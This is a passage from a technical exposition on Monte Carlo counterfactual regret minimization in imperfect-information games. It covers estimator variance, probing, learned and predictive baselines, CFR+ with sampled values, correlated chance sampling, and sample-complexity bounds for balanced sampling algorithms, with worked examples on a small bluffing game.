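The theorems apply to the exact average of the strategies from all $T$ rounds. An implementation that uses stochastic or optimistic averaging estimates this average, and the bounds do not include the error in that estimate.

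None of this applies to the current strategy. Low regret limits how much a player has lost over the whole run, but the strategy on any single round can still be poor, as in the exact run on the bluffing game.

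## Variance and the estimators that reduce it

The convergence theorems require estimates that are bounded and unbiased given the past. Estimators that meet both conditions can still need very different numbers of iterations, because some have much higher variance than others.

### Why long games give noisy estimates

Outcome sampling divides by the probability of the updating player's own sampled actions, which shrinks with every decision. Suppose the player samples actions by coin flip, and an information set lies behind ten of the player's own two-way decisions. On average, only one walk in 1,024 takes the ten actions that lead there. The counterfactual value excludes the player's own probability of reaching the information set, so nothing in the numerator offsets the division, and the value sampled on that walk is multiplied by 1,024. If the true value is 1 and nothing else is random,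 the estimate is 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased, but its variance is 1,023, and an eleventh decision would roughly double that. With the strategies held fixed, reducing the standard deviation of the average to 0.1 would take about 100,000 iterations.

Decisions after the information set also add noise, unless the player samples them from the current strategy. Each one multiplies the weight by $\sigma(a)/\xi(a)$, the ratio of the action's current probability to its sampling probability. This ratio averages 1, but its square averages $\sum_a \sigma(a)^2/\xi(a)$, which is above 1 whenever the two strategies differ. If the current strategy is 90–10 and the player samples 50–50, the average square is 1.64. For the product of ten of these ratios, it is about 141. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual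 Regret Minimization (VR-MCCFR)* that the corresponding factor in the regret bound is exponential in the length of the play.

External sampling avoids this growth, at the cost of longer iterations.

### Bounds that contain the variance

The 2009 bounds depend on how large an estimate could ever be. In their paper on generalized sampling, Gibson and colleagues replaced part of that worst case with the variance. For any unbiased estimator, with probability at least $1-p$,

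$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \;\le\; \left(\hat\Delta_i + \frac{\sqrt{\text{Var}}}{\sqrt p}\right)\frac{|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}$$

Here $\hat\Delta_i$ is the largest possible difference between the estimates for two actions at one information set. Var is the largest variance of the error in an estimated regret, over all rounds, information sets and actions. Replacing $\sqrt{\text{Var}}$ with its largest possible value under MCCFR gives the 2009 bound, apart from the constant $M_i$. The accompanying technical report by Gibson and colleagues restores that constant for estimators with suitable structure.

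The bound comes from a more general lemma that also allows biased and correlated errors. In the lemma, the variance term shrinks as $T$ grows, but the bias and the covariance between errors on different rounds do not.

Farina and colleagues give a variance-dependent version of their martingale bound, using an inequality of a type that goes back to David Freedman. For $T \ge 8$ and any comparison strategy $u$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-p$,

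$$R^T(u) \;\le\; \tilde R^T(u) + 4\max\left\{\sigma\beta,\; (M+\tilde M)\beta^2\right\}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\log\frac{3\log T}{2p}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the sum over all rounds of the error's variance given the past, and $M$ and $\tilde M$ limit the size of the true and estimated payoffs of any strategy on one round. If the total variance stays bounded, the added term grows only like $\log\log T$. If the variance is about the same on every round, the term grows like $\sqrt T$, as before, apart from the slowly growing factor $\beta$.

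The Freedman-type bound improves most on the Azuma–Hoeffding bound when large weights are rare. For the estimate that is 1,024 one time in 1,024, with a million iterations and $p = 0.01$, the Azuma–Hoeffding bound allows an average error of about 3.1, which is useless when the true value is 1. The Freedman-type bound allows about 0.35. With the same $T$ and $p$, the Freedman-type bound is weaker when the standard deviation exceeds about 27% of $\Delta + \tilde\Delta$, because of its factor of 4. It also needs the same union bound as before to cover best responses that depend on the samples, and a separate bound on $\tilde R^T(u)$.

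These results suggest that lower variance speeds convergence, but they do not prove it. They are upper bounds on regret, and the actual regret may be far lower, so comparing bounds can be misleading. For example, *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that CFR+ typically converges much faster than CFR, even though the best known bound for CFR+ is twice as large.

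A less noisy estimator can also lose in total time. If an iteration visits $c$ nodes, a budget of $B$ nodes pays for $B/c$ iterations, so the bound is proportional to

$$\left(\hat\Delta_i + \sqrt{\text{Var}/p}\right)\sqrt{c/B}$$

An estimator that needs four times as much computation per iteration must halve the expression in parentheses to be equally efficient. Gibson and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which exact counterfactual values have no variance but computing them requires traversing the whole tree.

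### Probing

Ordinary outcome sampling assigns a value of zero to every action it does not follow. Probing, which Gibson and colleagues introduced to test their theory, replaces each zero with the payoff from a single playout, in which both players use their current strategies from the skipped action onward. The algorithm does not update regrets during the playout.

The payoff of such a playout is an unbiased estimate of the action's value. The algorithm therefore has an unbiased estimate for every action, including those it did not follow, and no longer divides by the probability of following the action. The values it passes up the tree stay within the game's range of payoffs. The only remaining division is by the probability of the player's earlier sampled actions.

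In the bluffing game, probing player 2's other reply immediately gives its exact payoff, so outcome sampling with probing produces the same regrets for player 2 as external sampling. The variance of the first regret for calling falls from 1.1875 to 0.5625, and the average number of visited histories rises from 3.5 to 4.

Gibson and colleagues measured the variance in six-card Goofspiel during a run of exact CFR. They always followed the lowest and highest bids, and each of the others with probability 1/2. On every iteration they made 1,000 walks with each estimator, without updating anything, and recorded the variance of the estimated value at the start of the game. Over 1,000 iterations, this variance averaged 0.295 for MCCFR and 0.133 with probing. The standard deviation, which enters the bound, fell by about a third.

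They then compared exploitability over time, averaging five runs of each method:

| Game | Improvement in final exploitability | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, seven cards | 31% | Yes |
| Bluff, two dice each | 10% | No |
| Limit Texas hold'em, cards sorted into ten groups | 18% | Yes |

These percentages are the same whether exploitability is the full sum or half of it. In Goofspiel, probing reached MCCFR's final exploitability in nearly half the time, including the time spent on probes. Gibson and colleagues used their knowledge of each game to choose which actions to sample, but both methods used the same choices. *CFR-MIX* (2021), a method for games with combinatorial action spaces, later used probing to collect its regret data.

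### Control variates

A baseline also replaces the zeros, but with a stored guess instead of a new playout. The guess improves the estimate for the sampled action too, through a standard statistical technique called control variates.

The company with two warehouses can use it. Suppose that last year it counted every box and found 95 in the small warehouse and 880 in the large one, 975 in all. This year it only needs to estimate the change. If it picks the small warehouse, which happens with probability 1/4, it finds 5 more boxes than last year and estimates 975 + 5 ÷ 1/4 = 995. If it picks the large one, it finds 20 more and estimates 975 + 20 ÷ 3/4 ≈ 1,002. The probability-weighted average is still exactly 1,000, but the two possible estimates are much closer together than the earlier 400 and 1,200.

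In general, let $X$ be a noisy estimate and $Y$ another random quantity with a known average $\mu_Y$. Then $X - Y + \mu_Y$ has the same average as $X$, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

This is an improvement if the covariance is more than half the variance of $Y$. If it is less, subtracting $Y$ adds noise.

In MCCFR, the baseline $b(h,a)$ is a guess at the value of action $a$ at history $h$. In the notation of Davis and colleagues, where $q(h,a)$ is the probability of sampling $a$ at $h$, the corrected value is

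$$\hat u_b(h,a) = \begin{cases} b(h,a) + \dfrac{\hat u_b(ha) - b(h,a)}{q(h,a)} & \text{if the walk took } a\\[2mm] b(h,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An iteration of outcome sampling with baselines runs like this:

1. Draw one complete play and return its payoff.
2. At the last decision, use the formula to correct the value of the sampled action, and use the baselines as the values of the others.
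3. Average these values using the current strategy's probabilities, and return the average to the previous history.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the start of the game. Chance events get the same correction.
5. At the updating player's information sets, compute regrets from the corrected values, with the usual importance weight for reaching the history.
6. Update the baselines along the path.

Step 3 passes a value up the game tree that already includes the corrections from later in the game, so noise is also reduced at earlier decisions. Schmid and colleagues call this bootstrapping. The estimates remain unbiased for any baselines fixed before the draw.

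Suppose player 1 holds a Low card in the bluffing game, both players' current strategies choose each action with probability 1/2, and the algorithm samples actions with the same probabilities. The true value of betting is −0.5 for player 1. Suppose the stored baselines for player 1's payoff are −1.5 for a call, +0.5 for a fold and −0.5 for a bet. The first two are each off by 0.5.

If the play is Low–bet–call, the corrected value of a call is −1.5 + (−2 + 1.5) ÷ 1/2 = −2.5. A fold keeps its baseline of 0.5, so the average after the bet is −1. One step up, the corrected value of betting is −0.5 + (−1 + 0.5) ÷ 1/2 = −1.5. The other plays work the same way:

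| Play | Probability | Value of betting, no baselines | Value of betting, with baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low–bet–call | 1/4 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Low–bet–fold | 1/4 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Low–check | 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Variance | | 4.75 | 0.5 |

Even these rough baselines remove almost nine tenths of the variance. For a single action that is sampled with probability $q$ and leads to a known value $u$, a baseline $b$ leaves a variance of $(u-b)^2(1-q)/q$. Using no baseline is equivalent to setting $b = 0$, so a baseline reduces the variance if it is closer to $u$ than zero is.

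Davis and colleagues prove a similar bound for whole plays. It sums the squared baseline errors at all later actions, each multiplied by the square of the action's probability under the current strategies and divided by the action's sampling probability. Small sampling probabilities still magnify the errors, but accurate baselines keep those errors small.

### Learning the baselines

VR-MCCFR, a method from Schmid and colleagues, stores one baseline for each action at each information set. Each baseline starts at zero and moves halfway towards every new corrected value. The method needs no knowledge of the game and adds little work to each iteration.

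In Leduc poker, adding baselines to MCCFR made it converge about ten times faster and reduced the variance of its values by about three orders of magnitude. These experiments used the vector form of sampling that Davis and colleagues later named public outcome sampling. Adding the update rule of CFR+ as well gave a much larger speedup. The combination, VR-MCCFR+, reached in one million iterations an exploitability that plain MCCFR needed about 250 million iterations to reach.

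Schmid and colleagues also ran VR-MCCFR+ with exact values as baselines. This requires too much computation for practical use, but it shows how much improving the baselines could help. The version with exact values was far ahead at first, but the version with learned baselines had nearly caught up by one million iterations, so better baselines would mainly have helped earlier in the run.

In ablation tests, the method improved very little on plain MCCFR when it used one baseline per information set instead of one per action, or when it did not use bootstrapping.

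### Baselines for individual histories

A baseline for an information set gives an action the same value in every history in that set. In the bluffing game, calling earns player 2 −2 against High and +2 against Low. When both cards are equally likely, these payoffs average to 0, so even a perfectly learned information-set baseline for calling is 0, which is the same as having no baseline.

Davis and colleagues instead store a separate baseline for every history. The algorithm plays both sides and deals the cards, so it has access to the full history. It can safely use this information to estimate values because the strategies still depend only on information sets.

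The table gives player 2's sampled regret for calling when both players' strategies and player 2's sampling strategy choose each action with probability 1/2. If player 1 checks, the regret is 0.

| Baselines | After High–bet: call sampled / fold sampled | After Low–bet: call sampled / fold sampled | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 / +1 | +2 / +1 | 1.1875 |
| Exact average for the information set | −1.5 / +0.5 | +2.5 / +0.5 | 1.0625 |
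| Exact for each history | −0.5 / −0.5 | +1.5 / +1.5 | 0.5625 |

With exact history baselines, the choice of sampled reply adds no variance. The remaining variance, 0.5625, comes only from which history the play reached. Of this, 0.5 comes from whether a bet was made with High or Low, and 0.0625 from whether player 1 bet at all. Davis and colleagues identify the same three sources in general: the rest of the play, the history within the information set, and the choice of which information sets to update.

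In Leduc poker with uniform sampling, VR-MCCFR's information-set baselines did only modestly better than no baseline, and history baselines did significantly better. The gap was smaller when the algorithm sampled the opponent's actions from the current strategy. Davis and colleagues also tried a fixed baseline, which used the value each history would have if both players always matched bets and never raised. It also did well, but with public outcome sampling it fell behind later in the run because it does not learn.

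In another test, player 2 paid player 1 an extra 100 chips after every game. This has no effect on how anyone should play, but it makes zero a very poor estimate of every value. Every learned baseline had a large advantage over using none. Information-set baselines did relatively well early in this test because whatever they learned from one history applied immediately to the others in the set.

History baselines use more memory, because their number grows with the size of the whole game tree. One-Card Poker with 500 cards would need millions of them.

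### Predictive baselines and zero variance

A learned history baseline averages the values of past strategies, so it lags behind the current strategy. The predictive baseline of Davis and colleagues avoids this delay. After the algorithm updates the regrets along a sampled path, those regrets determine the strategy it will use there on the next iteration. The algorithm computes a second set of values for the path using that strategy and stores them as the new baselines.

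Under ordinary outcome sampling, some baselines still become outdated. If a play in the bluffing game goes through Low–bet, player 2's calling probability changes. This also changes the value of betting with High, because player 2 cannot tell the two cards apart. However, the algorithm updates only the baselines on the Low path.

Public outcome sampling solves this problem by updating all the histories that look the same to an outside observer. Whenever the strategy changes at an information set, the same walk updates the baselines of every history the change affects. Davis and colleagues prove that if the algorithm has sampled every terminal history below $h$ at least once, the predictive baselines at $h$ are exact, so the estimated value of $h$ has zero variance whenever the walk reaches $h$.

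Sampling every terminal history at random could take a very long time. Davis and colleagues suggest two ways to meet the condition from the start. The algorithm can walk the full tree on its first iteration, or it can begin with a strategy whose values are already known everywhere and use those values as the first baselines.

Even when the theorem applies, sampled CFR differs from full CFR because each walk updates only part of the tree. In the bluffing game, public outcome sampling with exact baselines gives player 2's regret for calling as 0.5 when player 1 bets and 0 when player 1 checks. The variance is 0.0625, and it comes entirely from whether the walk reaches player 2's decision.

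In the Leduc experiments, the measured variance of the counterfactual values dropped to zero with predictive baselines. Learned history baselines left some variance, but less than a tenth of that with information-set baselines. The predictive version converged only slightly faster than the learned history version, and only in early iterations, so removing the remaining variance once it is small does little to reduce exploitability.

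An algorithm can also avoid variance by calculating quantities where possible instead of sampling them. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) studies a version of follow-the-regularized-leader that adds a penalty to the payoffs and learns by outcome sampling. The penalty measures how far a strategy is from a reference strategy, commonly using the Kullback–Leibler divergence or its reverse. With the reverse form, the sampled history determines the penalty exactly, so estimating it adds no further randomness, and the estimated counterfactual values have lower variance.

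### CFR+ and noisy samples

*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014) introduced CFR+ as a method that traverses the whole game tree. CFR+ differs from CFR by resetting negative regret totals to zero after each update, updating the players alternately, and giving later strategies more weight in the average. The reset lets an action return to play as soon as it starts to do well, without its gains first having to offset a large negative total.

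CFR+ did worse than plain MCCFR when it used sampled values. When Schmid and colleagues compared the two on Leduc poker, they performed similarly for the first million iterations. By about ten million, sampled CFR+ was visibly behind, and the gap kept growing.

The likely reason is that the reset treats positive and negative errors differently. Suppose an action's true regret is −0.1 on every round, and sampling adds an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In plain MCCFR the errors mostly cancel, so after 1,000 rounds the total is around −100, with a standard deviation of about 32, and the player has long since stopped using the action. CFR+ resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero but keeps any increase from positive errors. With exact values the total would always be zero, but with sampling it averages nearly 5 in the long run and is often positive, so the player keeps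 returning to a bad action.

The long-run average of such a total is roughly the variance divided by twice the size of the negative drift, so reducing the variance tenfold reduces the spurious regret about tenfold. This fits Schmid and colleagues' finding that the update rule of CFR+ slowed MCCFR down without baselines but sped it up with them. Davis and colleagues then used the resets and the weighted averaging in all their experiments. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* also combines the reset with a baseline, which a neural network learns.

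A later experiment by Li and colleagues supports the explanation. They used external sampling in Leduc poker to test two update rules that gradually discount old regrets. Linear CFR discounts positive and negative totals equally, and reduced exploitability by 24% after 300,000 visited nodes. Discounted CFR, with its usual settings, halves negative totals on every round but hardly reduces positive ones later in the run. It produced exploitability about 4% higher than the ordinary update did.

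### Choosing draws whose errors cancel

Baselines correct the value of a sample after the algorithm has drawn it. The algorithm can also reduce noise by choosing samples so that their errors offset each other.

One such method compares two actions using the same random draws. Suppose player 1 compares always betting with always checking against a player 2 who calls half the time. Betting averages 1.5 with High and −0.5 with Low, and checking earns 1 and −1. If we evaluate both options with the same card, betting is ahead by exactly 0.5 every time. If we draw a separate card for each, the difference still averages 0.5, but its variance is 2.

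According to *OSCC* (2026), a comparison of two options that share random draws stays unbiased if each option on its own still receives correctly distributed draws. Sharing the draws reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two results, so it increases the variance when the covariance is negative. *OSCC* therefore estimates the covariance from the results instead of assuming that it is positive. External sampling already benefits from shared draws because it tries all of the updating player's actions after the same deal and the same earlier moves by the opponent.

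In the correlated chance sampling of Li and colleagues, each chance node keeps its own point on a circle from one visit to the next, which links its draws across iterations and spreads them evenly. After $N$ visits, the frequency of any outcome differs from its true probability by at most a constant times $\log(N+1)/N$, while the error with independent draws is typically about $1/\sqrt N$. In a 30,000-iteration run on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the largest error in outcome frequency at each chance node averaged 0.00003 across nodes. With independent draws, the error at the first deal would typically be about 0.002.

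Li and colleagues compared this method with independent draws in external sampling. They used 200 pairs of runs for each small game and 25 pairs for each of four endgames from two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They counted the visits to each chance node in separate runs of 1,000 iterations but reported no count for Goofspiel or Liar's Dice.

| Game | Length of each run | Reduction in final exploitability | Median visits per chance node |
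|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 800,000 nodes | 27.6% | 678 |
| Leduc poker | 1.5 million nodes | 24.6% | 27 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 4 million nodes | 4.3% | – |
| Liar's Dice | 150,000 nodes | None detected | – |
| Four hold'em endgames | 2 million iterations | None detected | 3 to 10 |

The improvement in Leduc poker was just as large after 3 million nodes. It was 34% and 19% in versions with 10 and 12 cards. Combining correlated draws with Linear CFR reduced exploitability by 43% compared with using neither. A simpler scheme, which pairs each random number $u$ with $1-u$, gave an improvement of only 5% in Leduc poker and none in Kuhn poker.

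The method needs chance nodes that the algorithm visits many times, because the sequence cannot balance a single sample. This may explain the endgame results. In a reduced version of hold'em, which also showed no detectable gain, the algorithm visited three quarters of the chance nodes only once in the 1,000 iterations counted. Goofspiel's chance nodes get many visits, but its point cards affect both players alike, so much of their effect on the regrets may already cancel.

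The Liar's Dice result is harder to explain because, like Kuhn poker, the game has all its chance events at the start. The runs were short, and exploitability was still about 0.5 at the end, compared with about 0.003 in Kuhn poker. A longer run might give a different result.

Correlated draws and baselines can be combined, because one changes the samples and the other changes the values computed from them. Li and colleagues tested correlated draws with a simple baseline for the opponent's sampled actions. The draws still reduced exploitability by 29% in Kuhn poker and 26% in Leduc poker, but the baseline made no detectable difference, with or without correlated draws. The baseline was a much more limited correction than VR-MCCFR's, and external sampling has no large importance weights for a baseline to offset. The 250-fold speedup is therefore weak evidence of what baselines would add to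 external sampling.

The correlation that helps in practice also causes the bias described earlier. A persistent sequence is meant to make the covariance between errors on different rounds negative, but it may not be negative once the strategies respond to past draws. Li and colleagues prove that the bias at one chance node on one iteration is at most $2G\delta$. Here $G$ is the largest effect the draw can have on the quantity of interest, and $\delta$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the run so far reveals about the point's next position. If $\delta$ is close to 1, the bound is no better than assuming the worst case. No result yet shows that these biases stay small when added up over a whole run.

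Choosing a new starting point for every walk restores the standard guarantee only by removing the correlation. A walk visits each chance node at most once, so it would use only the first draw of each new sequence, which is an ordinary independent draw.

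## How many samples are needed

For any target exploitability, the regret bounds give a number of iterations that is guaranteed to be enough, or enough with high probability if the algorithm samples. In the bluffing game, these numbers can be calculated by hand and are far larger than the number exact CFR needs.

### Guarantees for the bluffing game

Payoffs in the bluffing game span a range of Δ = 4, each decision has two actions, and the structural constants are $M_1 = \sqrt2$ and $M_2 = 1$. Suppose the target exploitability is 0.1. For exact CFR, exploitability is at most the sum of the two players' regret bounds:

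$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{|A|}\,(M_1+M_2)}{\sqrt T} \;=\; \frac{4\cdot 1.414\cdot 2.414}{\sqrt T} \;\approx\; \frac{13.66}{\sqrt T}$$

This equals 0.1 when $\sqrt T$ is 136.6, so about 18,700 iterations are enough.

For external sampling, the 2009 bound multiplies this by $1+\sqrt2/\sqrt p$, which is 7.32 for $p = 0.05$. The required number of iterations grows with the square of that factor, so it increases about 53.6 times, to 1.0 million. Both players' bounds then hold with probability at least 0.9.

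The logarithmic bound instead adds a sampling term of $(\Delta+\tilde\Delta)\sqrt{2\log(N_i/p)}$ for each player, where $N_i$ is the number of pure strategies. With external sampling, $\tilde\Delta$ is also 4. Player 1 has four pure strategies and player 2 has two, so the terms are $8\sqrt{2\log 80} \approx 23.7$ and $8\sqrt{2\log 40} \approx 21.7$. Adding these to the 13.66 gives a bound of $59.1/\sqrt T$, which falls to 0.1 after about 350,000 iterations.

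When outcome sampling makes every choice by a coin flip, the least likely plays, such as High–bet–call, have probability δ = 1/8. The 2009 bound is eight times as large as for external sampling, and the number of iterations it requires is 64 times as large. The bound is looser than necessary if the opponent's actions are sampled from the current strategy, because no importance weight then exceeds 2.

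| Algorithm | Bound | Iterations that guarantee 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact CFR | Deterministic | 18,700 |
| External sampling | 2009 | 1.0 million |
| External sampling | Logarithmic, with union bound | 0.35 million |
| Outcome sampling, δ = 1/8 | 2009 | 64 million |
| Outcome sampling, weights of at most 2 | 2009 | 4.0 million |
| Outcome sampling, weights of at most 2 | Logarithmic, with union bound | 0.91 million |

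With $p$ at one in a million, external sampling needs 37 billion iterations by the 2009 bound and 1.0 million by the logarithmic one.

These figures are worst-case guarantees for all games with the same payoff range, number of actions and structural constants, so they don't predict how long a particular run will take. If we continue the exact run from the first section, the exploitability of its average strategies first falls below 0.1 on iteration 27, about 700 times sooner than the guarantee.

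The guarantees can still help compare methods. In the bluffing game, 18,700 full walks of eleven histories each touch about 205,000 nodes. External sampling touches up to ten nodes per iteration, counting one walk for each player, so its 0.35 million iterations touch up to 3.5 million nodes, which makes its guarantee worse. In One-Card Poker with 500 cards, the 2009 bound again requires about 54 times as many iterations as exact CFR, but Lanctot and colleagues measured sampled iterations as 280,000 times faster. Even by this weaker bound, the guaranteed running time is therefore about 5,000 times shorter with sampling.

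### Ten decisions in a row

For outcome sampling, the regret bound contains a factor of $1/\delta$, which becomes $1/\delta^2$ in the bound on the number of iterations. In a game with ten two-way decisions, sampling actions uniformly gives each play a probability of $\delta = 1/1{,}024$, so $1/\delta^2$ is about 1.05 million. With three actions at each decision, it is about 3.5 billion.

The balanced strategy of Farina and colleagues helps when the tree is lopsided. For the player who can stop or continue up to ten times, it reduces $1/\delta^2$ from 1.05 million to 121. It doesn't reduce $1/\delta^2$ for a full binary tree, where all 1,024 endings are already equally likely.

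A player with ten two-way decisions doesn't need a million times as many samples. That factor comes partly from the proof, and later work on a harder version of the problem removed it.

### Learning from episodes alone

So far the program has had the rules of the game. It can deal the cards, play both sides and go back to try another action, and its work is measured by the number of nodes it visits. In other settings the rules are unknown, or the program can only use a simulator that plays from start to finish. The natural measure is then the number of episodes, meaning complete plays.

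Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023) study this problem under bandit feedback in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*. After each episode, a player sees only their own information sets, actions and payoffs. The opponent's cards and actions stay hidden, except for what the player can infer. In the bluffing game, player 2 loses 1 after folding and never learns whether the card was High or Low. Bandit feedback allows outcome sampling but rules out external sampling, which has to try several actions after the same deal.

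In the results below, the two players have $X$ and $Y$ information sets, with $A$ and $B$ actions at each. An episode has $H$ steps, each with a payoff between 0 and 1, and ε is the target exploitability. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

In *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) proved that the number of episodes needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ times a polynomial in the size of the game. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times at the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

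*Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (Kozuno, Ménard and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm, IXOMD, that needs on the order of $(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$ samples. It combines online mirror descent with implicit exploration, which adds a small constant γ to the denominator of each importance weight. With γ = 0.01, a sequence of actions that the current strategy plays one time in 1,000 gets a weight of 1/0.011, about 91, instead of 1,000.

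This estimate is deliberately biased. IXOMD works with losses, the amount by which a payoff falls short of the maximum, and on average it records only 9% of the loss from that rare sequence, compared with 98% for a sequence with probability 1/2. Rarely tried actions therefore look better than they are, which encourages the player to try them. The bias shrinks as γ gets smaller, so a longer run can use a smaller γ.

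Bai and colleagues also list a 2021 method by Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm with a guarantee of $(X^4A^3+Y^4B^3)/\varepsilon^2$, but it may not belong on the list. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, object that its guarantee holds only against a fixed comparison strategy and so does not bound exploitability. The proof for MCCFR closes the same gap with a union bound.

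Bai and colleagues then reduced the number of episodes to $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of $H$. In One-Card Poker with 500 cards, each player has 1,000 information sets with two actions each, so $X^2A+Y^2B$ is 4 million and $XA+YB$ is 4,000.

### Balanced sampling

The improvement depends on how a player divides exploration between large and small parts of the tree. Suppose a player first chooses Left or Right. Left leads to a single second decision, while Right leads to one of nine, depending on what the opponent does. Every decision has two actions.

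If the player chooses Left or Right by coin flip, half of all episodes go to the single decision on the left. The nine on the right share the other half, so each gets one episode in 18 if the opponent's moves lead to them equally often. The player learns the left decision quickly and the others slowly.

Balanced sampling chooses each action in proportion to the number of decision points below it, so the player goes right nine times in ten. Each of the ten second decisions then gets one episode in ten.

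It also works when the opponent does not spread the visits evenly. Write $\mu^*(x,a)$ for the probability that the player's own balanced choices lead to information set $x$ and then to action $a$, and $\mu(x,a)$ for the same probability under any other strategy. Summed over one layer of the tree, meaning all the information sets at the same step,

$$\sum_{x,a} \frac{\mu(x,a)}{\mu^*(x,a)} \;=\; \text{number of information sets in the layer} \times \text{number of actions}$$

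In the example, the right-hand side is 10 · 2 = 20. The sum for a strategy that always goes left and then takes a fixed action has one term, 1 ÷ (1/10 · 1/2) = 20. The sum for one that always goes right has nine terms of 1 ÷ (9/10 · 1/2), which also add up to 20. With coin-flip sampling, the two sums would be 4 and 36. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed to learn a layer grows in proportion to the larger sum, so reducing that sum from 36 to 20 cuts the number of episodes by almost half, even in this small tree.

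Bai and colleagues use a separate balanced strategy for each layer of the game, whereas Farina and colleagues had balanced only the endings. To explore layer $h$, the player chooses each earlier action with probability proportional to the number of layer-$h$ information sets below it, then chooses uniformly among the actions at layer $h$.

The player has to know these numbers in advance. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because a single walk of the tree provides them. In a very large game even one walk may be impractical, although the player only has to count their own information sets, which in poker are far fewer than the histories.

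### Balanced CFR and Balanced OMD

Balanced CFR is a form of MCCFR that plays one episode for every layer of the tree. A round for player 1 goes as follows:

1. For each layer $h$, play one episode. Player 1 uses the balanced strategy for layer $h$ up to and including that layer, and the current strategy afterwards. Player 2 uses their current strategy throughout.
2. Add up player 1's losses from layer $h$ to the end of the episode.
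3. Divide this total by $\mu^*(x,a)$, where $x$ is the information set that the episode visited in layer $h$ and $a$ is the action player 1 took there. This is the estimated loss for $a$. All other actions in the layer get an estimate of zero.
4. Update the strategy at each visited information set.

Player 2 then does the same while player 1's strategy stays fixed, so a round takes $2H$ episodes. The output is the average of the current strategies, weighted by reach as in CFR.

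The estimate is unbiased. Its only importance weight comes from the balanced choices that led to the action, because the player follows the current strategy after layer $h$.

Bai and colleagues update the strategy with Hedge, which multiplies each action's probability by $e^{-\text{rate}\,\cdot\,\text{loss}}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They make the learning rate at each information set proportional to $\mu^*(x,a)$. In the example, an action at the left decision has a weight of 20 and a learning rate of 0.05η, while an action at the right decision has a weight of 2.2 and a rate of 0.45η. The weight and the rate cancel in both cases, so the exponent is −η times the observed loss, and a rare visit can never cause a huge jump in the strategy.

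Balanced CFR needs on the order of $H^4(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If regret matching is used instead of Hedge, $A$ and $B$ in this expression become $A^2$ and $B^2$. Regret matching has no learning rate to tune, so the extra episodes may be acceptable when there are few actions.

Balanced OMD is a variant of IXOMD that needs only one episode per round and $H^3(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in total. At each information set, it divides mirror descent's penalty for changing the strategy by the balanced probability of reaching that set, and scales the implicit-exploration constant by the same probability. Each update changes the strategy only at the information sets visited in that episode.

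The two algorithms also have different guarantees during learning. Balanced OMD plays its current strategy, and its regret is low against any opponent. Balanced CFR bounds the regret of the strategies it stores, but it plays exploratory ones, which may do badly. This difference doesn't matter if the only goal is to compute an equilibrium.

### Lower bounds

Bai and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses. In the game they use for the proof, a player makes $H$ choices from $A$ actions, which gives $A^H$ possible sequences. One sequence may give a slightly higher average reward than the others, and the player can find it only by testing each sequence about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The number of sequences is about the same as the number of information sets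 times the number of actions, so the total number of tests is of order $XA/\varepsilon^2$. When both players are learning, the total is of order $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$.

*Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) sharpened this result. Bai and colleagues had bounded the average error, while the 2022 bound applies to algorithms that only have to succeed with high probability, and it has an extra factor of $H$ when the number of actions can vary between information sets.

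A simple game shows where this factor comes from. A player chooses once among $K$ actions and then receives the same payoff $H$ times, with no further choices. The total payoff spans a range of $H$, so finding the best action to within $\varepsilon$ takes $KH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The game has $KH$ actions in total, counting the forced moves, so the number of episodes is $H$ times the number of actions, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. If every information set must have the same number of actions, and that number is at least two, there can be no forced moves and the extra factor disappears.

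Fiegel and colleagues match both bounds, up to logarithms, with an algorithm called Balanced FTRL. They also give Adaptive FTRL, which does not have to know the tree. It estimates from the episodes how often the opponent and chance have led to each information set, and lowers the learning rate there as this total grows. The table gives the guarantees for a fixed number of actions per information set, as stated for general games:

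| Algorithm | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms | Must know the tree |
|---|---|---|
| IXOMD | $H^2(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$ | No |
| Balanced CFR | $H^4(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Balanced OMD | $H^3(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Balanced FTRL | $H(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Adaptive FTRL | $H^2(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | No |

With suitable learning rates, Balanced FTRL also loses its factor of $H$ when the number of actions is fixed, as the lower bound allows.

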